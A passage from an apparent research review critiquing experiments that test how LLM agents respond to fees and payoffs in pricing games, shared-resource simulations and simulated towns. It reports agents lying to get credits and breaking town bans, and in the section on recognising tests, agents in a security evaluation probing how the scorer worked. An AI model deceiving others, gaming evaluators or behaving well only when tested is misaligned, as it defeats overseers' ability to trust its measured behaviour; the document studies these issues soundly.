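$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff} \mid \text{expected play}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{own payoff} \mid \text{same strategy}]$$

The weight $\kappa$ was one half. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. If the first player has cooperated, a self-interested second player defects, because 90 is more than 81. The moral agent also considers what would happen if both players used its strategy. If that strategy is to cooperate first and return cooperation, each gets 81. If it is to cooperate first but exploit a partner who does so, one gets 34 and the other 90, an average of 62. At this weight, returning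 cooperation is the better strategy.

Lu and colleagues then put the models into Fish and colleagues' pricing game, with the same demand formula and the same two prompts. All three versions of GPT-4o read the same instructions and faced the same payoff rule. A persona would have been part of the prompt, where it could conflict with other instructions and anyone could delete it. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to the prompt, so a regulator could not detect it by reading the prompt.

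Lu and colleagues also described GPT-4o as self-interested or moral in its prompt. Cooperation in the simple games stayed high and depended little on the payoffs. The comparison with fine-tuning is uneven because the prompts described the preferences only in words, while the training examples included hundreds of worked calculations.

The table shows average prices in the last 20 of 300 rounds, over three runs.

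| Pair of sellers | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices under both prompts. With the profit prompt, the moral pair charged 0.20 less than the original pair, so training could affect the price about as much as the prompt's wording did.

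But the moral pair charged less than the self-interested pair under both prompts, and the moral formula predicts that it should charge more. The "other player" in the formula is the rival seller, and buyers don't appear in it. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. If both sellers maximized only those earnings, they would charge the monopoly price of 1.925. With $\kappa$ at one half, the equilibrium price in a single round is about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for self-interested sellers. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the moral pair's low prices consistent with the moral preferences.

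Perhaps the moral version learned a general idea of decent behaviour from its examples and applied it to customers. Training on any set of games might also lower prices. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning a third version on unrelated examples.

The self-interested version also departed from its intended motive by always cooperating when it moved first, even when its stated expectations favoured defection. In one game, those expectations implied about 28 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that their selection of training examples may be responsible, since cooperating first was the best choice in many of them. The model seems to have learned some of the choices in the examples without the reason for them.

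Even so, fine-tuning avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies' models. All three versions began as the same model, and fine-tuning hardly changed how accurately it answered short factual questions. But as a side effect, it made the model much harder to talk into breaking its safety rules.

### A shared lake and a common fund

Other studies test many models in the same game. GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, has five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk to each other. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, it recovers fully. If fewer than 5 tons remain, it collapses.

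All five agents use the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim to study relationships between agents, justifies this on the grounds that differences in capability alone could lead some agents to dominate or exploit others.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on the lake and on each of two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models never did, and several of them used up the resource in the first month of every run. In those runs each agent got 20 tons, but it would have got 120 over the year by taking 10 tons a month.

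A selfish agent has a reason to hold back here. If the other four take 10 tons each in the first month, an agent that takes the remaining 60 ends the fishery and earns half of what it could have earned by the end of the year. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects. As evidence, they report that the resource lasted significantly longer when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the added sentence gives the sustainable limit and warns that the resource will shrink if everyone exceeds it. The prompt therefore supplies part of the calculation, and it may also hint at how the researchers want the agent to behave.

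The choice of model affected survival more than one agent's stated goal did. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with a selfish goal to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Most other models had a survival rate of zero even without the newcomer.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SanctSim to test contributions to a common fund. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens of game currency in each of 15 rounds. Each agent joins one of two groups and decides how much to pay into its group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. In one group, members can also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

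| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | >99% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the four ordinary models, two of which are in the table. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability may impair cooperation. But the three o3-mini rows show one model at different levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with effort. The low contributions of reasoning models may therefore come from some other part of their training. The average payoff for o3-mini fell as effort rose, probably because agents punished each other more, and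 each punishment destroys 4 tokens.

Better reasoning should have different effects in the two games. In the lake game, restraint can benefit the agent that shows it. In a fund with seven members, an agent that contributes 1 token gets back only 0.23. A model that calculates well and pursues its own payoff might therefore preserve the lake but contribute nothing to the fund. The SanctSim prompts also didn't state a goal, so the models may have interpreted the aim of the game differently.

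All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Researchers have since tested newer models in altered versions of the commons game, so the scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 53%. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) covers eleven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, in a version where some agents have more power than others. Some models, such as o4-mini, answered several kinds of test question about the game almost perfectly but kept the resource going for less time than GPT-4o and o3. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played a version in which agents can die. In one setting, the models averaged between 0.8 and 1.6 survivors. In some others, GPT-5.4 Mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had none.

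### Five towns

The longest of these comparisons, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same buildings, roles, starting resources and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Agents could propose laws and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. Each of four towns ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

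| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, and three agents survived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town "several times" but don't give the number, and their figures come from one run per town. They report that the general outcome was the same in the repeats, and they do not claim to rank the models. They work at Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems.

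The violation rates do little to explain why the models differed. GPT-5-mini's town had few violations, but its agents never voted, visited few buildings and all died, which looks more like a failure to manage daily life than a peaceful disposition. How risky a model appears also depends on the indicator used. Claude's agents committed no violence, theft or arson, but their town had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none.

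Grok agents' violation rate in the mixed town was about a tenth of the rate in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The evidence is weak, because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. The rate for the all-Grok town also covers only the few days before all the agents there died.

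### An incentive effect in one model

Most of these experiments show that models behave differently under the same incentives. An incentive effect is the change in one model's behaviour when the payoff rule changes. If $Y(M,u)$ is the average behaviour of model $M$ under payoff rule $u$, the effect of moving to a new rule $u'$ is

$$\Delta(M) = Y(M,u') - Y(M,u)$$

Two models can have different $Y$ but the same $\Delta$. They can also start from the same $Y$ and respond in opposite directions, as some models did to larger penalties in the rescaled prisoner's dilemma.

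A model's usual behaviour can also hide its response to incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o nearly always returned cooperation and o3-mini almost never did, so different payoffs could hardly change what either model did. An experimenter who tested only these models might conclude that incentives don't matter, even though o3-mini did what a payoff-maximising player would. Researchers can therefore attribute an effect measured on one model to the incentive in general only if it recurs in other models.

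Even when a rule lowers prices equally with two language models, it can move sellers' profits in opposite directions. When Keppo and colleagues limited one seller's data, the average price fell by about 0.23 with both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini. If both sellers charged the average price, profits per round would have fallen from about 33 to 26 with DeepSeek but risen from about 24 to 32 with GPT-5-mini, because the GPT-5-mini sellers had been charging far more than the monopoly price. Buyers paid less in both markets, but a regulator who judged the limit by sellers' profits would think it had worked with DeepSeek and backfired with GPT-5-mini.

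## How controlled the comparisons are, and whether they carry over to deployed agents

Researchers can change only one payoff in the simulator's code, but the prompt leaves most of the situation unstated. Changing the payoff in the prompt may also change how the model fills in the unstated parts.

### One price, many inferences

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this with 40 supermarket products. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at one of the products, priced anywhere from zero to twice the usual amount, and asked it to fill in missing details. When the price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and more days until the expiry date.

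None of these details should depend on a price that an experimenter picks at random. In Gui and Toubia's survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted a product as its price rose. The simulated customers became more willing to buy as the price rose from a low level, and less willing only at higher prices. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia excluded the price of zero.

They explain it by an ambiguity in the prompt. If $Y$ is the purchase and $D$ is the price, the prompt could be asking for either of two probabilities:

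$$P(Y \mid do(D)) \quad \text{or} \quad P(Y \mid D)$$

The expression on the left is the chance of a purchase when somebody sets the price to a given value. The one on the right is the chance when the price happens to have that value, perhaps because everything in the shop is expensive. An experiment is meant to estimate the first, but most of a model's training text reflects the second.

A fee in a simulation could have similar side effects. In the processor queue, an agent might infer from an 80-dollar fee for a favour that the operator disapproves of favours, or that favours are valuable enough to sell, though neither idea is in the payoff rule. Other inferences are part of the incentive effect. For example, if A expects fewer favours from C because C has to pay too, A is responding to the fee as game theory assumes.

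Adding details to the prompt to fix this can distort behaviour in another way. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers compare prices less closely. In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of traits describing each customer from 14 to 30. The model's predictions of real choices improved at first and then got worse, perhaps because it gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

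Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment's design. In their revised prompt, they explain that a survey draws the price at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error in every model they tested, with reductions ranging from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large.

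The revised prompt also changes the model's job from acting as a customer to predicting, as an expert, what customers do. Some of the improvement may come from this change. The same change would be a problem in a study of pricing agents, because the model would be predicting what a seller would charge instead of acting as the seller.

### When the agent itself is the subject

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, accept that changing a prompt can also change other things the model assumes. They treat this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result from one setting holds in others. In their example, a model hires a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands, and a minimum wage raises the lowest demands to 15 dollars an hour. The minimum wage affected who got the job more when the prompt gave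 a reference wage of 12 dollars. Without a reference wage, the model may infer the usual wage from the applicants' demands, as a human manager might well do.

Because the researchers set the wages at random, they can still conclude that the change in the prompt caused the change in hiring. But they don't know whether the effect would be the same in a setting that supplies the missing details.

Horton and colleagues use models to learn about people. Researchers who study the risks of AI agents usually want to know about the agents themselves, so they have a stronger reply to the objection. If a seller reads about a fee, infers that it is in a luxury market and raises its price, that inference is part of its behaviour, and buyers pay more whatever the reason. An operator who announces the same fee in the same words to the same model has reason to expect a similar result.

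But this reply doesn't establish whether the incentive or the wording caused the effect. If agents stop doing favours because the word "fee" suggests disapproval, a one-cent fee might work as well as an 80-dollar one, and rewording the rules later might undo the effect. If they weigh the cost, the amount matters and the wording should matter little.

A deployed agent may also not need to make this inference. The simulated customer had to guess past prices because the prompt left them out, whereas a deployed pricing agent may have years of sales records. Horton and colleagues note that a field experiment has the advantage that the real setting supplies all the relevant information. A simulation with a short prompt can therefore measure an agent's real behaviour in a situation that the deployed agent never faces.

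### What a harmless rewording does

Researchers can separate a fee's effect from that of its wording by measuring the effect of rewording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not good evidence on its own that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

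Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt changes both the variable being studied and the words that express it. They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. If adding a fee changed 3% of a prompt, the control would reword about 3% of the prompt without adding the fee.

They applied this control to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and about six would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold if there were no effects. The same approach still found a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

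The direction of a change can help distinguish the effect of a fee from that of a harmless rewording, because theory often predicts which way a fee will push behaviour, while a rewording could push it either way. Researchers also need a sensitive measure. If the probability that an agent does a favour falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its most likely choice stays the same, so a count of changed choices can miss the effect. Sampling the same decision many times would reveal it.

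### The same persona in a different layout

The model gives one answer in these medical tests, but in a repeated game each choice enters both players' histories and can influence every later round. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per version, in which the persona always describes a strategic agent that wants to maximise its payoff. The versions differ only in whether the persona is laid out as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

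Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The layout changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The model must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the paragraph, although its instructions in both versions were to maximise its payoff.

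Other choices mattered less. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds usually moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation.

Using the same layout in both versions of a payoff comparison removes the direct effect of layout. But if that layout makes an agent cooperate almost every time, it can still hide the agent's response to a new reward, just as a model's usual behaviour can.

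### Did the prompts stay fixed?

Huang and colleagues claim to keep roles, prompts and objectives fixed when they change a feature of the interaction, but many of their experiments don't fit this description.

| Experiment | What differs between versions |
|---|---|
| Three sellers | Advice and a persona in the prompt |
| Processor queue | The fee for a favour |
| Three-step project | A warning in the prompt, and the rewards and times |
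| Bargaining | What the supplier knows about the purchaser |
| Faulty phone | The mix of agents, and the opinion that the moderator's prompt gives it |
| Treatment plan | Text about a colleague's experience in two agents' prompts |
| Festival plan | The summary agent's prompt |
| Shared server | The priority of the goals in each agent's prompt |

Part of the problem is how they use the word "prompt". They count a cue about authority as a feature of the interaction, although it reaches the agents as text. It would be more accurate to say that they keep the rest of the prompt fixed, but even this would not be true of the shared server, where the objective changes.

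In the treatment experiment, five agents handle a medical case in turn. The second recommends the plan that follows clinical guidelines. The third, prompted to be a biased senior clinician, recommends a worse one. The final plan was the worse one in all ten runs when the prompts of the last two agents emphasised the clinician's experience, and the better one in all ten runs without this text. The added text clearly had an effect, but to check that the claim of experience was responsible, the researchers could instead add text of equal length about something irrelevant, such as how long the clinician has lived in the city.

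The festival experiment has a more serious flaw. Three agents with conflicting cultural norms plan a festival, and a fourth summarises their positions and scores their agreement from 0 to 10. In one version, the fourth agent also proposes compromises. Scores rose above 8 in all three runs of that version, but in only one of the three runs without proposals, and only at times. But the fourth agent may have rated its own proposals generously. An independent judge could score both versions instead.

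On the shared server, each of five agents requests between 2 and 8 units of computing power, and the server has 20. If the total request $T$ is more than 20, an agent that requests $x$ receives

$$x \left(\frac{20}{T}\right)^2$$

If all five agents request 4, each receives 4. If one of them requests 8 instead, it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8. An agent receives more by requesting more, whatever the others do, but if all five request 8, each receives only 2.

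Agents told to put their own task first wasted more capacity than agents told to put avoiding overload first or agents given both goals without a priority. Some overload occurred under every version of the instructions. The payoff rule was the same throughout, so this experiment compares stated goals. It supports Huang and colleagues' view that instructions alone may not solve the problem, but it can't show that changing the payoffs would work better.

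Of their fifteen scenarios, only the queue and the three-step project compare different fees or rewards.

### What three or five runs can show

Both experiments had very few runs. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge such results. It holds the total number of failures fixed and calculates the probability that they would be split between the conditions in a way at least as unlikely as the observed split if the condition made no difference.

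In the project experiment, one version never failed in three runs, while the version with two poorly paid steps failed in all three. There are 20 ways to place three failures among six runs. In two of them, all the failures fall in the same version, so

$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10$$

With three runs per version, no result can give a smaller p-value. These two versions also differed in all their rewards and times. The table shows two-sided p-values for other results.

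| Result | $p$ |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 against 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 0 of 4 against 4 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 0 of 5 against 3 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 0 of 5 against 4 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 0 of 10 against 10 of 10 | 0.00001 |

The third row is the difference in collusion between sellers with long-term advice and sellers that also had the patient persona. The last row is the treatment experiment, which shows that ten runs are more than enough when an effect is total. For the queue, Huang and colleagues report six trials. If these cover both fees, the smallest possible value is 0.067, however the trials were divided between them.

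A high value doesn't mean that there is no effect. Suppose one version's true failure rate is 20% and another's is 80%. Even with an effect this large, three runs of each would produce the clearest possible result, no failures for the first and three for the second, only about 26% of the time.

The drone relay produced 128 reports from eight runs. Reports in the same run share a history, so counting rounds instead of runs would make the sample look larger than it is. The persona-layout experiment avoids this mistake by treating each run as one observation.

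### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the experiment, for instance from having read about the game in training. Horton and colleagues compare a student who has memorised that both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma with one who can find the equilibrium of an unfamiliar game. The first student would look rational in the standard game but not if the payoffs changed.

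They looked for memorised answers in a survey about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods or events, plus ten designed to draw different answers. They report that the main pattern held. A similar check for the prisoner's dilemma would disguise the game as a story about, say, two farmers who share a pump.

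Agents' ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem for research on risk, because an agent might behave well only when it detects one. The AI evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, their apparent main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that a test's scoring can influence agents, though it doesn't show that they behave better in tests. A simulated seller might likewise choose the price it expects an examiner to approve of, whatever profit the payoff rule offers.

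This makes Gui and Toubia's remedy awkward for studies of agents, because telling a seller that researchers drew its fee at random also tells it that it is in an experiment. Researchers could run the simulation with and without this notice to see whether it changes behaviour. If behaviour stayed the same, either recognising the experiment has no effect or the agent recognised it both times.

### Evidence from real markets

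The two-seller pricing experiments with language models took place in simulated markets, as did Huang and colleagues' trading experiment. The rise in margins at German petrol stations happened in a real market, but the pricing software had no prompt to interpret. The rise also followed the adoption of algorithms, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the incentives of sellers that already used them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in an evaluation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary commercial use.

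Studies that use models to predict human behaviour give a rough idea of how far to trust simulations. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison with 70 American experiments in which the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. A simulation of agents might likewise rank several fees correctly but overstate their effects. In those studies, however, the model simulated a person, whereas a simulated pricing agent can be the same model that a firm deploys, with the same weights.

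Deployed agents could respond less to a new fee than simulated ones, because the fee may be one line among thousands in their input and they may have long records that already suggest a good price. But if an agent ignores a fee and loses money, its owner can rewrite the prompt or switch to another model. Simulations with a fixed prompt leave out this intervention by the owner.

An online marketplace could measure both responses by randomly assigning different fees to separate product markets. It should vary fees by market rather than by seller, because a fee on one seller affects its competitors' prices. It would send every seller the same notice except for the fee amount. Price changes before a firm edits its prompt would show how the agent responds, and later changes would also include the firm's response. The marketplace would need firms to share a record of their edits.

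### A better test of the queue fee

The queue experiment could separate incentives from wording with far fewer resources. Researchers could run it with and without a rule that lets an agent pass another whose stage no longer fits in the cheap hours, since that rule determines whether a favour is worth paying for.

Suppose A and B have each finished their first stage and nobody has done a favour. There are 8 cheap hours left, and the queue is C, A, B. B can pay to move A to the front. If it doesn't, C uses 6 hours and B cannot finish. If it does, A uses 4 hours, completes its job and leaves. C is then at the front, but its stage needs 6 hours and only 4 are left. If B may pass C, B can run its own 4-hour stage and finish. If not, B has paid and still cannot finish.

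B has 500 dollars and its last stage costs 120, so it can afford a fee of up to 380. If the prompt states that finishing matters more than saving money, the best choices are as follows.

| Fee | B may pass C | B may not pass C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do the favour | Either |
| 80 | Do the favour | Refuse |
| 360 | Do the favour | Refuse |
| 400 | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that simply dislikes fees would refuse to pay 80 under both rules. One that weighs the consequences would pay 360 if it may pass C but refuse to pay 400. Let $F$ be the share of replies in which B does the favour. The main measure is

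$$D = (F_{360} - F_{400})_{\text{may pass}} - (F_{360} - F_{400})_{\text{may not pass}}$$

The number in the prompt changes in the same way under both rules, but it should affect the decision only if B may pass. $D$ is therefore 1 for an agent that always makes the best choice and 0 for one that reacts to the numbers alone.

Researchers should write the rules in ten ways, half as paragraphs and half as lists. The wording should differ between versions about as much as it does when a fee is added. Researchers should also test each version with every amount of money multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, which keeps the fee the same relative to B's budget. With eight combinations of fee and queue rule, ten wordings, three scales and five samples of each, one model would make 1,200 decisions. Four models from different companies would make 4,800, and each decision needs only one reply.

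A comprehension check would include questions about how much money B has left after paying and which stage runs next. Separate copies of the model should answer these questions so that the answers don't enter the history of the agent that makes the decision. Researchers should separately report results for models that fail the check, since they may ignore an incentive only because they have misread the rules.

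The five samples from one wording are not independent evidence that an effect holds across wordings, so researchers should calculate $D$ once per wording for each model. If wording alone determined the sign of $D$, positive and negative values would be equally likely, and the two-sided probability of getting the same sign in all ten wordings would be $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002. The probability of getting the same sign in at least nine of the ten would be about 0.02. A smaller batch could repeat the fees of 360 and 400 with a notice that this is an experiment.

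Tests of single decisions miss alliances that form over several moves, so the researchers should also run the whole queue with three agents. Testing fees of 0 and 80 under both queue rules gives four versions. With 45 runs of each version, or 180 per model, Fisher's test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of runs with favours. The researchers should count each run once and report how many jobs were finished as well as how many favours the agents did.

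If $D$ is close to 1 across wordings, scales and models, the agents are responding to how the fee affects their chances of finishing. If $D$ is high in only one layout, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* would class the result as "implementation-sensitive". If $D$ is near zero but a fee of 80 reduces favours under both queue rules, the agents are probably reacting to the mention of a fee, and the operator could then try charging 1 dollar.
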